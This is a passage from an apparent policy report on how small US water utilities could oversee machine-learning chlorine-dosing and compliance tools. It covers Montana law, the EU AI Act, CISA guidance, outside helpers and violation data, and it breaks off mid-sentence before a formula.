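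The original bill was much stronger. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, it would have required the deployer to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. An earlier text from the Montana Legislature (2025) also called for a fallback tested by the deployer and a plan to run the facility without the AI. Legislators removed these provisions, which are the ones a small utility most needs.

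The enacted duty is weak. The deployer writes the policy after it starts using the system, and the act has no deadline, filing requirement or penalty. The act calls an AI system "critical" if it makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", a phrase it does not define. The act also excludes most chatbots that have an acceptable use policy, so an operator could ask one for a chlorine dose without triggering the duty.

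Although the act has no size threshold, it may require more of the smallest utilities than of larger ones. A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance. A system serving 5,000 people already has a federally required emergency plan and could argue that it is enough, even if it never mentions the tool. A system serving 500 is not federally required to have a plan and would have to write a new one.

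### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides duties between the vendor (the "provider") and the utility (the "deployer"). The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in water supply.

The Act does not make clear whether a chlorine tool is a safety component. It defines one as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers health, safety or property. A closed-loop tool that could halve the chlorine residual seems to fit the second part. However, the Act's preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect it directly but are not necessary for it to function, and gives water pressure monitoring as an example. On that reading, a model that raises an alarm about the residual would count, while one that sets the dose might be ordinary process control.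 The definition is binding and the preamble only helps to interpret it, so a vendor would be unwise to assume that a dosing tool is exempt. Office assistants and most demand forecasts would normally not be safety components.

The Act requires the vendor of a high-risk tool to design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 sets out the user's duties. The table covers whether a utility with two employees could meet those duties.

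| Duty under Article 26 | At a two-person utility |
|---|---|
| Follow the vendor's instructions | Feasible if they are short and fit the plant |
| Assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | A licence, vendor training and a written rule on overrides cover the first three; support is harder |
| Keep input data relevant and representative, where the utility controls them | Calibrate the sensors and tell the vendor about changes to the plant |
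| Monitor the tool, and report risks and serious incidents | About an hour and a half of checks a week, plus knowing whom to call |
| Suspend use if the tool may present a risk | Possible only if staff can run the plant without it |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months, where the utility controls them | Easy, though a hosted tool's logs may be with the vendor |
| Tell workers before using the tool | One conversation |

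Support is difficult to provide because a small utility has so little spare staff time. Two people working 40 hours each can cover at most 80 of the 168 hours in a week, and fewer if their shifts overlap. When one is on holiday and the other is repairing a main, nobody is overseeing the tool. The Act does not require anyone to watch the screen constantly, so a two-person utility could probably comply if it used an advisory tool once a day. A closed-loop tool that runs all night would be much harder to justify without an independent alarm and somebody outside the utility to call.

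The Act has no general exemption for small users, but it offers some relief. Users of water supply tools do not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, although many public bodies must do so for other high-risk systems. The maximum fine for breaking Article 26 is the higher of €15 million and 3 percent of annual turnover, but for small and medium-sized enterprises it is the lower of the two. For a utility with a turnover of €400,000, that would be €12,000. Town-owned utilities may not qualify for the lower limit, because the EU's standard definition of such enterprises generally excludes companies in which public bodies control 25 percent or more. Each country decides whether and to what extent it fines public bodies.

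The Act's high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027 for water supply tools, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

A utility could take on a vendor's duties by accident. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. A utility might do this by connecting a general chatbot to its alarms and relying on it to protect the water, though an operator who asks a chatbot one question about chlorine probably does not. A staff of two could not realistically meet a provider's testing and documentation requirements.

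### What CISA expects of vendors

American agencies have instead told buyers what to demand. CISA published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025 with the FBI, the National Security Agency and agencies from six other countries. Operational technology means equipment, such as PLCs and SCADA systems, that monitors or controls physical processes.

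CISA advises owners to negotiate contracts that require the vendor to describe any AI features explicitly, list the software components, and explain where the models run. The vendor should also tell customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice. This warning is especially valuable to a small utility, which may never see enough of a tool's mistakes to recognise a pattern, but it does not cover every model change. Owners should also ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection and keep control over when to disable its AI features.

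CISA recommends that plants be able to fall back on ordinary automation or manual operation, and that AI do little active control without a person in the loop. It also prefers designs that send data out of the plant without giving the AI system lasting access to it. An advisory tool can work this way, but a hosted closed-loop tool can't easily. CISA adds that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for plant equipment.

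The guidance suits organisations larger than most water utilities. It describes a governance structure with senior leadership, AI experts and a cybersecurity team, and recommends testing a tool on separate equipment before using it in production. Even Russellville, with its 26 employees, could not follow much of this. The guidance is also voluntary and places no duty on vendors, so a utility that has to accept a vendor's standard terms may get none of what it asks for.

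### Should small utilities be exempt?

The best argument for exempting small utilities is that paperwork costs about the same whatever the size of the system. Suppose the documents for one tool take 40 hours a year at $40 an hour, or $1,600. That is $20 a year per connection in a village with 80 connections, but five cents in a city with 32,000. An operator who spends those hours writing a policy also has less time to test the water. If the paperwork deterred a small utility from using a good advisory tool, its customers could be worse off, since the recruit in the earlier example had far fewer bad days with the tool than without it.

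But under-treated water is just as dangerous to drink when it comes from a small system. The exemptions also apply to the same utilities. A system with 400 customers can have no risk assessment, take one chlorine sample a day, and have little bargaining power with its vendor. It is also the least likely to have anyone on staff who would notice a bad model without being required to check for one.

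The case for a threshold based on harm is weaker when many utilities share a vendor. The Congressional Research Service notes that water systems, unlike electricity networks, are generally not interconnected, so an attack on one would affect only its own community. But if a vendor's tool sets the chlorine dose in 500 towns of 1,000 people, one faulty update could affect 500,000 people, even though each town is well below the threshold of 3,300 people.

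A reasonable compromise would exempt small utilities from most of the paperwork but not from the physical safeguards. Any plant with a closed-loop tool should have a working hand switch, an independent alarm and a daily hand-held test, and an inspector could check all three in a few minutes. The vendor should provide the documentation, since it can write it once for all its customers. This duty could apply above a threshold based on the total number of people the vendor's tool serves, so that a vendor dosing water for 500,000 people could not avoid it by selling only to small towns.

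## Who else could check the tools?

A state inspector can test a hand switch every few years, but someone also has to judge whether the model behind a dosing tool works well. A utility with one operator can rarely do that, and the vendor is not impartial. Several outside organizations that already help small utilities with other problems could take on some of this work.

| Who | Skill with models | Independence from the vendor | Time to respond | Cost to the utility | Who suffers from one mistake |
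|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling adviser | Low, but strong on treatment | High | Hours | Little or nothing | Utilities on the adviser's round |
| State agency | Mostly low | High | Days | Nothing | Users of the tool across the state |
| Neighbouring utility | Depends on its size | High | Hours | A returned favour or a shared salary | Two or three towns |
| Contract operator | Varies | Low if it sells the tool | Hours | A regular fee | All its clients |
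| Company that buys systems | Can afford specialists | Chooses the tool itself | Hours to a day | Higher bills | All the systems it owns |
| University | High | High, unless its staff founded the vendor | Weeks | Usually a grant | Everyone who relies on the study |
| Independent tester | High | High, unless the vendor pays | Months | A fee that buyers can share | Everyone who relies on the test |

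*Rough judgements, not measurements.*

Most people who can reach a small utility within hours know little about machine-learning models, while specialists take weeks to arrive. The utility therefore probably needs both a specialist to test the tool before purchase and someone nearby to call when it goes wrong.

### Circuit riders

Circuit riders are advisers who drive from one small utility to the next, helping with treatment, compliance and loan applications. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) pays for them, and the National Rural Water Association employs them through its state affiliates. In May 2026, USDA announced a new five-year contract with the association that covers all 50 states and Puerto Rico (USDA, 2026).

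Hill told Congress about Hodges, Alabama, where the superintendent was badly hurt in a car accident and nobody else in town knew how to run the water system. The city clerk called Hill, and a specialist from the state association arrived within an hour. The association supplied a temporary certified operator, and the town never lost service or violated its permit. Hill sits on the association's board and had reason to choose a success story, but few other helpers could have arrived that fast.

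A circuit rider called out about a dosing tool could do a hand-held chlorine test, switch the pump to manual control and help the operator choose a dose. Few riders could tell whether the vendor had fitted the model properly. However, a rider who visits many towns might notice that the recommended dose fell in three of them in the same week, a pattern that no single operator could see and that would suggest the model had changed.

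The riders' time is limited. In March 2026, a group of members of Congress asked for $24.6 million for the programme in fiscal 2027, the minimum they thought necessary to maintain its staff, in a letter published by Rep. Wied's office (2026). By the letter's counts, the country has about 58,000 small water and wastewater systems, so this comes to about $420 per system, or about four hours a year at $100 an hour. The checks described earlier for a chlorine tool take an hour and a half a week, so riders could teach an operator to do them but could not do them for the operator.

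Congress has considered giving riders a role in security. The Congressional Record's *Rural Areas* index lists two bills from March 2025 that would add cybersecurity help to the programme. In *Written Testimony of Nicole Tisdale* (2026), Tisdale, who has worked as a consultant for the National Rural Water Association, proposed a separate corps of cybersecurity riders at $25 million a year, which would roughly double current spending. She also asked for AI security tools designed for utilities with one operator. These proposals deal with hackers, not bad doses, but a rider who already asks who can connect to the PLC could also ask whether a model sets any doses and how the operator turns it off.

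### Federal money in 2025 and 2026

The president's budget request for fiscal 2026 included money for the circuit riders but none for USDA's separate grants for technical assistance on water and waste, according to the Congressional Research Service's *USDA Rural Development Program Appropriations*.

For fiscal 2027, the White House proposed cutting the two state revolving funds, the main federal sources of money for water infrastructure, by roughly 90 percent. The water news organisation Circle of Blue reports that a House committee approved a much smaller cut in June, which would leave the drinking water fund with $911 million, 19 percent less than before. Jessica Kramer, who heads EPA's water office, defended the White House's cuts by saying that states had $14.8 billion they had not yet committed to projects. Denise Schmidt of the Environmental Policy Innovation Center, which helps utilities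 with funding, answered that "uncommitted does not mean unneeded". The center's data from 15 states support her point. Small systems proposed 61 percent of the drinking water projects, but only about a third of their projects advanced to the next stage. A town that cannot get a loan may also have to put off buying the hand switches and chlorine analysers that make a tool safer to use.

EPA pays for technical assistance too. Hill complained that the agency had recently split an offer of about $79 million among many providers, some with no experience of running rural utilities. The rural associations compete for this money, so Hill has an interest in the matter. GAO's *Rural Water Infrastructure* (2026) gives the complaint some support, finding that EPA did not give its assistance providers guidance to make sure they learn about local capacity and use local knowledge. The audit concerned communities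 with no water or sewer utility, but the same weakness would matter for a dosing tool. An adviser from another state may understand the software but not know that the river turns brown whenever a particular quarry floods.

Help against hackers has also shrunk. State officials told McLaughlin that their work had become harder since the Trump administration cut the federal cybersecurity workforce.

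### State agencies and neighbours

A state agency has no product to sell, and it has legal authority that an adviser lacks. Massachusetts and New Mexico already review models that predict which pipes are lead, so state staff can learn to ask sensible questions about such models. A state could also list which utilities use which dosing tools. If one utility reported a fault, the state could email the others using that tool the same day.

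The state agency that could check the tools also punishes violations. In *Regional Partnership Program* (2026), the Rural Community Assistance Partnership and the National Rural Water Association claim that small systems often receive a violation immediately, with no chance to negotiate. If operators believe this, they will hesitate to tell the state that their tool has been underdosing. They may be more willing to call a circuit rider.

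Neighbouring utilities are easier to ask. Milman and her team at the University of Massachusetts surveyed small systems across the country about working with others and got 5,660 responses, a 13 percent response rate. *Views of Small Community Water Systems on Partnerships and Partnership-Related Policies* (Milman, McAuliffe and colleagues, 2026) reports that 27 percent had an informal partnership under way, such as lending equipment or giving advice, and 7 percent shared staff. Respondents expected partnerships to help most with unexpected events, which would include a dosing tool failing at night.

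Advice already spreads this way in Idaho. Chelsie Johnson runs public works in Wilder, a city of about 1,500 people, and meets her counterparts from nearby towns every few months. Cybersecurity Dive reports that at one meeting she showed them how to set up multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The same group could compare logs from a dosing tool. But its members would have trouble judging the model itself, and a larger utility with its own chemists may not want to help. Some of Milman's respondents said the larger utilities they had approached were unwilling to put in the effort.

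### Contract operators

Mogollon Water Management runs 11 small systems in the White Mountains of Arizona. Circle of Blue reports that the smallest has 29 connections and the largest about 1,100. Their boards consist of volunteers, and most have never managed a construction project costing more than $50,000. There is no sign that Mogollon uses machine-learning tools, but a company like it could check one better than any of its clients could alone. One employee could learn the tool properly and apply that knowledge at all 11 systems.

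Contracting is also common. Milman and colleagues found that 33 percent of their respondents had a long-term service contract in progress. Of those with contracting experience, 42 percent had hired certified operators under contract.

The contractor's staff still have little time for each system. A technician who visited 11 systems in an eight-hour day would have under 44 minutes for each, including the drive. The daily checks on a chlorine tool take about eight minutes, so they would fit if the plants were close together, but plants in a mountain range may not be. If the contractor misunderstood the tool, it would probably make the same mistake at every plant.

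A contract operator that also sells the tool has a conflict of interest. The employee who should overrule a bad recommendation works for the company that profits from the tool, and each override is evidence against the product. The company also keeps the log that would show how often the tool was wrong. If the company runs the plant for a fixed fee and buys the chemicals itself, it also saves money when the tool recommends less chlorine. An honest company could still do good work, but the town could not easily tell. The acceptance rates that Jacobs reported have a similar weakness.

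A town can reduce the problem cheaply. It can put the tool in a separate contract, so that it can drop the tool without losing its operator. It can also require the company to disclose any commission, and keep its own copy of the log. A board member can learn in an afternoon to do a hand-held chlorine test, and then test the water weekly at a tap the company does not choose.

### Companies that buy small systems

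Some private companies buy struggling systems outright. Trust in Water, which promotes private water providers, has published a white paper on communities in West Virginia, Missouri and Pennsylvania where such companies stabilised failing systems, according to Water Online's *Trust In Water Highlights Ways Private, Regulated Water Providers Are Partnering*. The industry benefits from publicising these stories. Records and reporting from outside the industry suggest that the companies do repair neglected systems, but at prices many customers resent.

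In Pulaski County, Missouri, the state regulator's lawyers asked a court in October 2024 to appoint a receiver for a water system that was breaking the rules. The owner replied that he had agreed to sell to St. Louis-based Central States Water Resources. Its subsidiary Confluence Rivers applied in August 2025 to take over, according to filings at the Missouri Public Service Commission. In July 2026, Confluence Rivers asked to raise its annual revenue by about 7 percent for water and 11 percent for sewers to pay for infrastructure, according to the commission's *PSC Sets Intervention Deadline in Confluence Rivers WSIRA Case* (2026).

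Central States has a longer record in Mississippi, where it arrived in 2021 and owns 123 small water and sewer systems with 28,000 customers. The company says it has invested $27 million there, or about $960 per customer, and brought 35 sewer systems back into compliance. In one subdivision, Wellsgate, the previous owner had connected an unpermitted well that mixed untreated groundwater with the treated supply, according to a Mississippi Today investigation carried by the Clarke County Tribune. Central States spent about $1.5 million on improvements there and proposed raising the average water bill from $12 to $47. Customers elsewhere in the state complained that their bills had tripled with no visible change in service. In February 2025 the state's utility regulators voted two to one against another increase, and the company appealed.

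An owner of this size can afford a specialist to oversee its models. An engineer costing $120,000 a year would add about $4 to each of the 28,000 customers' annual bills, compared with $1,500 in a village with 80 connections. But the owner would also choose the tool and could install the same one everywhere. Customers cannot vote the company out, and the utility regulators who review its prices may never look at its software.

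*Effectiveness of public versus private ownership*, an academic study of more than two million violation records, found that publicly owned water systems had significantly more violations than privately owned ones, at least in some categories. This does not show that selling a failing system to a private owner will fix it, because "private" covers both companies like Central States and the owner of a trailer park.

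### Would merging utilities help?

Consolidation would address the shortage of skill directly by replacing many small utilities with fewer large ones. Circle of Blue reports that Manny Teodoro of the University of Wisconsin puts the target size at about 20,000 connections, or 60,000 people. At that size, the most serious water quality violations are much rarer and running costs are more reasonable. About 55 million Americans get their water from systems that each serve fewer than 10,000 people. Some 900 utilities of Teodoro's target size could replace the roughly 45,000 that serve them today, and each could probably employ somebody who understands models.

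Widespread consolidation will not happen soon. RCAP counts 4,650 fewer community water systems than in 2000, an average drop of under 200 a year. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center once estimated that consolidating enough utilities to meet public health goals would take about 110 years at the pace of the time.

Most small utilities do not want to merge, either. In the survey by Milman and colleagues, 72 percent of respondents saw no benefit in consolidation for their system. Some feared that a bigger neighbour would ignore their customers' interests, or that their few customers would have to pay for the whole connecting pipe. Others thought that no larger utility would want them. Distance is also an obstacle, since a pipe across 20 miles of empty country may cost more than a village could ever repay.

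These objections deserve weight because the people raising them know their towns. But 94 percent of the respondents had no experience of consolidation, and systems already absorbed by a neighbour could not respond. The opposite bias may affect the Water Education Foundation's *Survey* item, which describes improvements in water quality and infrastructure at 78 systems that had consolidated. Systems that regretted consolidating may have been less likely to reply. *Water system consolidation and partnerships*, a research project's web page, notes that very little empirical research exists to guide these policies.

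Two utilities can also merge their management without connecting their pipes. Each village keeps its well and treatment plant, while one office employs the operators, buys the software and answers the alarms. This works even when the villages are too far apart to connect their systems, and it provides most of the benefit of a full merger for overseeing a tool, though not for replacing an old plant. It still takes control away from the town board, which is often the main objection.

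### Countries with fewer utilities

The United Kingdom and Australia have consolidated their water utilities much further than the United States. The UNC Environmental Finance Center (2019) counted 32 regulated water utilities in the UK and 82 water suppliers in Australia, compared with more than 51,000 community water systems in the US. The average utility serves about two million people in the UK, 300,000 in Australia and just over 6,000 in the US.

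A British utility should therefore be able to oversee a dosing tool largely with its own staff. It can employ data scientists, try the tool at one plant before installing it at others, and bargain with the vendor as a major customer. In Japan and Canada, where municipalities run most water supplies, a small town is in much the same position as an American one and has to find specialists outside its own staff.

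The counts show what a large utility can afford, not how well it checks its models. A large utility also still has local work to do. A remote plant in the Scottish Highlands has its own stream and sensors, and somebody has to drive there to test the water. A bad decision at head office could also affect far more people than one made in a village in Arizona.

### Project Franklin and the Water Watch Center

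The most ambitious attempt to share expertise among small American utilities concerns security. DEF CON, a hacker conference, started Project Franklin with the University of Chicago and the National Rural Water Association to send volunteer security experts to small utilities. The project began with six utilities in four states, according to the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy's *Cyber volunteer task force aimed at staving off attacks on water utilities* (2024).

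Nearly 450 people volunteered for the project, according to SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026). Yet Cybersecurity Dive reports that by summer 2026 it had sent only 27 of them to 21 utilities and was still working with six. Most visits were meant to be short, but some utilities dropped out because other duties kept their staff busy. Jake Braun, the project's founder, described a utility with two employees, one of whom also had to run the town's Fourth of July parade.

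The project also looked at the free services that security companies offer water utilities and found most of them useless. Braun called them "free like a puppy", because they required an expensive device or a consultant to interpret the results. The Cyber Readiness Institute drew a similar lesson from its own pilot and recommended adding hands-on help. A free trial of a dosing tool could have the same problem if the utility has to buy an analyser first and nobody has time to compare the doses.

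On 7 August 2026, less than two weeks after the Minnesota attacks, the project launched the Water Watch Center. It pays five security companies to monitor the networks of utilities serving fewer than 10,000 people, which get the service free. Volunteers connect the equipment, and the National Rural Water Association collects what the companies find. The organisers have enough money for now, mostly from the philanthropist Craig Newmark. But Cybersecurity Dive reports that they hope to reach tens of thousands of utilities and think the federal government will eventually have to pay.

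The center looks for intruders, so it will not catch a bad chlorine dose. One security executive told SiliconANGLE that such monitoring is valuable only if it covers the plant's control equipment as well as its office computers. Even then, a bad dose would look normal if a legitimate model sent it over a legitimate connection. The way the center buys services is a more useful example. The five companies work in slightly different ways, and Braun wants to try them all to find the best approach. Nobody has yet run a similar trial for dosing tools.

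### Testing a tool once for many utilities

A group of small utilities could have a dosing tool independently tested before buying it together. University researchers have the skills, but some sell their own products, as the founder of Fontus Blue does, so the group would need to ask about such ties before hiring anyone.

The tester could do much of the work without affecting anyone's water. Vanderbilt University is building digital twins, which are computer simulations of water systems, to test automated defences against hackers. A similar simulation could feed a dosing tool the readings that a drifting analyser or a sudden flood would produce, and record what the tool recommends. The tester could also run several vendors' tools on the same set of past records from the group's plants.

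| What a shared trial can settle | What each utility must still check |
|---|---|
| How the tool handles missing, frozen or drifting readings | Whether its own sensors are accurate |
| Whether it warns the operator about unfamiliar water | Which conditions its own records cover |
| Whether a dose entered by hand stays entered | Whether the pump's hand switch works without the PLC |
| Whether a lost connection triggers the fallback dose | What the fallback dose should be |
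| Whether the vendor gives notice of model changes | Who is on call, and whether that person can switch the tool off |
| The error rate across the group | The error rate on its own water |

Utilities learn much more by pooling their results. If 20 utilities each make 30 checks and find no errors, the upper limit on the error rate falls from 10 percent for one utility's checks to 0.5 percent for all 600. A group is also more likely to see rare conditions. With 20 plants on rivers that flood independently, the chance that a one-year trial includes no five-year flood falls from 82 percent to about 2 percent. Neighbouring plants on the same river would flood together, so the group should include plants from different regions.

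However, the pooled figure is an average and can hide one bad site. A tool that was wrong 9 percent of the time at one plant and never wrong at the other 19 would have an average error rate of 0.45 percent, within the limit, but the town with the unusual river would still get about 33 bad doses a year. Each utility therefore needs its own trial in advisory mode, even after a good group result. The Water Research Foundation's planned replications of generative AI tools could also miss a bad site, since they do not have to record errors.

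If many utilities rely on one tester, they can also all fail together. Suppose a vendor sends a faulty update to 500 towns. If each town checks for itself and has a 70 percent chance of catching the fault, about 150 towns will follow the bad advice. If they all rely on one expert tester who catches 95 percent of such faults, the average number affected falls to 25, but one faulty update in 20 will affect all 500 towns. If the towns also keep up their own checks, the average falls to 7.5, and a fault that the tester misses will affect about 150 towns instead of 500.

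The group could reduce the damage further by having the vendor send each update to ten towns a week before the rest. If those towns checked independently and each had a 70 percent chance of catching the fault, at least one would almost certainly notice it in time to warn the other 490. A group that buys for 500 towns might persuade a vendor to release updates this way, though a single town hardly could.

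## Do the tools widen or narrow the compliance gap?

Small utilities break drinking water rules more often than large ones, and the difference in violation rates is the compliance gap. Machine-learning tools will narrow it if they prevent more violations at small utilities than at large ones, and widen it if they prevent more at large ones. Nobody has measured which is happening, but violation records show roughly what a tool could fix, and prices give some indication of which utilities will be able to afford one.

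### How big is the gap?

EPA's *Compliance Evaluation of Community Water Systems in the United States* (2024), a report to Congress, has the most detailed breakdown of violations by system size, with data for fiscal year 2021. About 6.5 percent of small systems had a health-based violation (a breach of a contaminant limit, a disinfectant limit or a treatment requirement), compared with about 4 percent of systems serving more than 10,000 people. Monitoring and reporting violations, which are failures to sample, report or notify, were much more common, affecting 33.2 percent of systems serving 500 people or fewer and 16.5 percent of those serving more than 100,000.

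More than nine in ten small systems had no recorded health-based violation. Size is a poor predictor of which ones did. In an EPA statistical model, size, ownership and water source together explained only about 2 percent of the variation in health-based violations. A programme that gave every small utility the same tool would mostly reach utilities with no recorded violation to fix.

The raw comparison probably understates the effect of size, because small systems mostly pump groundwater, which needs less treatment than river water. Among systems with the same type of source and owner, those serving 500 people or fewer had odds of a health-based violation about 2.8 times as high as those serving 10,001 to 100,000.

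Newer national figures do not break the rates down by system size. EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* reports that almost 3,000 community water systems, or about 6 percent, had a health-based violation in fiscal 2022, which is close to the 2021 rate. For 2023, EPA's *Providing Safe Drinking Water in America* reports lower rates of 4 percent for health-based violations and 20 percent for monitoring and reporting violations. But those rates cover all 148,541 public water systems, including campgrounds and petrol stations, so they do not show improvement.

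Some other figures make the gap look larger than it is. In 2023, 93 percent of the systems that EPA ranked as enforcement priorities served 3,300 people or fewer. But more than 87 percent of all public water systems serve fewer than 1,000, according to EPA's *Study on Intractable Public Water Systems Serving Fewer Than 1,000 People* (2022), so most systems on a randomly drawn list would also be small. Similarly, the California State Water Resources Control Board's *Drinking Water Program Annual Compliance Report* (2026) attributes about 83 percent of the state's 2025 violations of limits and treatment rules to non-community systems and to community systems with fewer than 500 connections. But these systems make up about 88 percent of California's public water systems, by the board's counts.

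Texas has a compliance gap for health-based violations, but not clearly for monitoring. The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Public Drinking Water Program 2025 Annual Compliance Report* (2026) reports that 5 percent of systems broke a health-based standard, and those systems served 3 percent of customers. The 20 percent with monitoring or reporting violations served 26 percent of customers, so they were larger than average. A few big cities could account for this, since 45 systems supply almost half of all Texans.

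### What the records miss

A utility that does not sample its water cannot detect a health-based violation, so a monitoring violation may hide one. Small utilities miss more samples, so the records probably undercount their health-based violations more than those of large utilities. They also have to take fewer samples, which gives them fewer chances to detect a violation. EPA puts the requirement at about 50 to more than 1,000 samples a year, depending on a system's size and water source.

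The table shows how this affects the gap, and what would happen if a reminder tool persuaded most small utilities to sample.

| Per 100 utilities | Large | Small, before reminders | Small, with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| In breach of a limit | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Take their samples | 95 | 70 | 95 |
| Recorded breaches | 4.75 | 7 | 9.5 |
| Monitoring violations | 5 | 30 | 5 |

*Invented figures. They assume that breaches are equally common at utilities that sample and utilities that do not.*

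Before the reminders, small utilities are in breach twice as often as large ones, but only about 1.5 times as often in the records. With the reminders, small utilities' recorded breaches rise by 36 percent although the water is the same. The tool would have uncovered existing breaches in the water customers were drinking, which is the first step towards fixing them, but an official who looked only at health-based violations would conclude that it had done harm.

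Violation counts also depend on inspectors. In 2019, 83 percent of the systems with health-based violations of the Ground Water Rule had failed to correct a defect that an inspector had found. Six state agencies reported 68 percent of that rule's violations, which suggests that states enforce it very differently. *Threats to Drinking Water Call for Stronger Regulation and Enforcement* (Epstein, Nost and colleagues) reports a steep drop in site visits in 2020. The number of community systems with health-based violations then fell by 15 percent in fiscal 2021. EPA suggests that its work with the states may have helped, but inspectors may also have found fewer problems because they made fewer visits.

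Finally, some "health-based" violations are about paperwork. Utilities had to submit a list of their service lines by 16 October 2024, and California recorded a treatment violation against each utility that missed the deadline. The state had 2 treatment violations under its lead and copper rules in 2023 and 700 in 2025, half of that year's violations of limits and treatment rules. A utility could have met the deadline by listing pipes as unknown, so many of these violations probably reflect a missing document rather than a new hazard. Epstein and colleagues found that health-based violations rose nationally in 2024 after a long decline, and the deadline may explain part of that rise.

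### Which health-based violations could a tool prevent?

The best guide is EPA's study of persistent violators, which covers 334 systems that each served fewer than 1,000 people and had an open health-based violation for at least three-quarters of each year from 2016 to 2018. About 240 were community water systems, and the rest were places such as schools and campgrounds. The 334 systems together served about 86,000 people and had 4,150 health-based violations.

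| Rule | Violations | Share | Usual remedy | What a tool might add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinfection byproducts | 1,310 | 32% | Better treatment, less chlorine or fresher water in the pipes | Dose advice; a flushing schedule |
| Arsenic | 940 | 23% | New treatment or a new source | Little until the treatment exists |
| Nitrate | 757 | 18% | New treatment or a new source | Little until the treatment exists |
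| Other inorganic chemicals | 388 | 9% | New treatment or a new source | Little until the treatment exists |
| Radionuclides | 321 | 8% | New treatment or a new source | Little until the treatment exists |
| Ground Water Rule | 174 | 4% | Repairing defects that inspectors found | Reminders of repair deadlines |
| Surface water treatment | 127 | 3% | Better filtration and disinfection | Dose advice; alarms |
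| Coliform bacteria | 107 | 3% | Repairing tanks and pipes | Alerts to test or inspect |
| Lead and copper | 26 | 1% | Corrosion control; replacing pipes | Predictions of where lead pipes are |

*Counts from EPA. The last two columns are rough judgements.*

Arsenic, nitrate, the other inorganic chemicals and radionuclides made up 58 percent of the violations. These contaminants usually come from the source water, and forecasting does not remove them. Hillview Water, in California, had wells with too much uranium and arsenic. Solving the problem took 24 years, including a 12-year, $19 million construction project for new wells, pipes, tanks and treatment. Once a treatment plant has been funded and built, a tool might help the operator decide when to replace a filter.

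Disinfection byproducts are a more promising target for these tools. They form when chlorine reacts with organic matter, and they can keep forming as the water sits in the pipes. EPA judges that many violations of the byproduct limits can be fixed with operational changes alone. A tool could help an operator remove more organic matter before adding chlorine, or predict which mains need flushing.

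Even so, many of the utilities have little control over the chemistry. Of the 94 community systems in the study with byproduct violations, 39 bought some or all of their water already treated. They can flush their pipes, but the wholesaler chooses the chlorine dose. If the violations were spread evenly across systems, those treating all their own water would account for roughly 770 of the 1,310 byproduct violations, or a little under a fifth of all the health-based violations in the study. Dose advice could prevent at most that many, and probably fewer, because some of those utilities have broken equipment. The water system serving Robeline and Marthaville, Louisiana, had byproduct violations caused by treatment failures, but its main tank also sprang holes in December 2016. Repairing the whole system would have cost $3 million, so it merged with a neighbouring system instead.

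A tool aimed only at reducing byproducts could also make a utility look more compliant while making its water less safe. The easiest way to reduce byproducts is to add less chlorine, which can leave too little to kill microbes. The byproduct violation would disappear from the records, but a utility that takes one chlorine sample a day might never record the underdosing.

These 334 systems are extreme cases, and the mix of violations is different across all community water systems. In 2021, byproducts accounted for 28 percent of health-based violations, the Ground Water Rule for 23 percent, and chemicals and radionuclides for 19 percent. In Texas in 2025, the two main groups of byproducts accounted for 46 percent and arsenic for 14 percent. A dosing tool could therefore matter more to an average violator than to the most persistent ones, although neither set of figures separates small systems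 from large.

### Missed samples and late reports

Monitoring and reporting violations are easier to prevent, and the most useful software for them may not need machine learning. EPA also identified 1,547 systems serving fewer than 1,000 people that had persistent violations of this kind, with a total of 47,732 violations over three years. That total overstates the number of mistakes, because states may record a separate violation for each contaminant when a utility misses one round of sampling.

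For most rules, the national database uses a single code for missed samples and late reports, but it separates them for the rule on coliform bacteria. Under that rule, the 1,547 systems had 5,530 violations for missed sampling and 532 for late reporting. If other rules follow the same pattern, about nine in ten of these failures happen before the utility has any results to report. A reminder to take samples would then prevent more violations than a program that drafts reports.

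Even with a reminder, someone still has to collect the sample, get it to a laboratory and pay for the analysis. In Texas, a contractor collects chemical samples for every utility, and the utility pays for the analysis. For 99.9 percent of the samples scheduled in 2025, the contractor either collected the sample or established that the site was inactive or unavailable. The two largest categories of monitoring and reporting violation in Texas, coliform bacteria and disinfectant residuals, involve tests that utilities do themselves. Together they made up 31 percent of the total. This suggests that software cannot easily replace a person who collects samples, although the comparison is not controlled and chemical monitoring violations still occur in Texas.

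Drafting tools could help with notices. Nearly a quarter of the persistent violators' monitoring and reporting violations were for failing to warn customers, send them the annual water quality report, or keep required records and plans. Many such violations stay open until the utility completes the missing document. About a third of all the monitoring and reporting violations on community systems' records in 2021 dated from earlier years. A clerk using a chatbot could probably complete several overdue notices in an afternoon, as long as someone checked the figures against the laboratory results. This would give customers information they should have received years ago, but it would not improve water quality.

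Tools can help only some of the owners who are unable to comply, and none who are unwilling. College View Park, a mobile home park in Nebraska with 66 connections, missed samples and paperwork for several years under a previous owner. A text reminder might have helped if that owner was forgetful, but not if the owner did not want to pay the laboratory. When EPA asked regulators about the 334 systems with persistent health-based violations, they described the owner or operator of 174 as unable or unwilling to provide safe and adequate service.

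Weather alerts are another cheap option. Lim (2026), in *Climate hazards expose distinct compliance vulnerabilities in US drinking water systems*, linked weather to monthly violations at 56,351 community systems from 2006 to 2020. Extreme rain raised the risk of several kinds of violation, including those for turbidity and coliform bacteria, by 8 to 13 percent. The turbidity effect was no longer statistically significant when Lim weighted systems by population, which suggests that it occurs mainly in smaller systems. A message telling the operator to test after a storm needs only a weather forecast and a phone number. However, Lim warns that requiring more samples without providing money or help could document the disparity between systems without reducing it.

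### Why the gap could widen

A tool's effect on the gap depends on who uses it and how much it helps them. Let *a* be the share of small utilities that use a tool and *e* the share of violations it prevents at each one. *A* and *E* are the same for large utilities. With the health-based rates from 2021, the gap in percentage points is:

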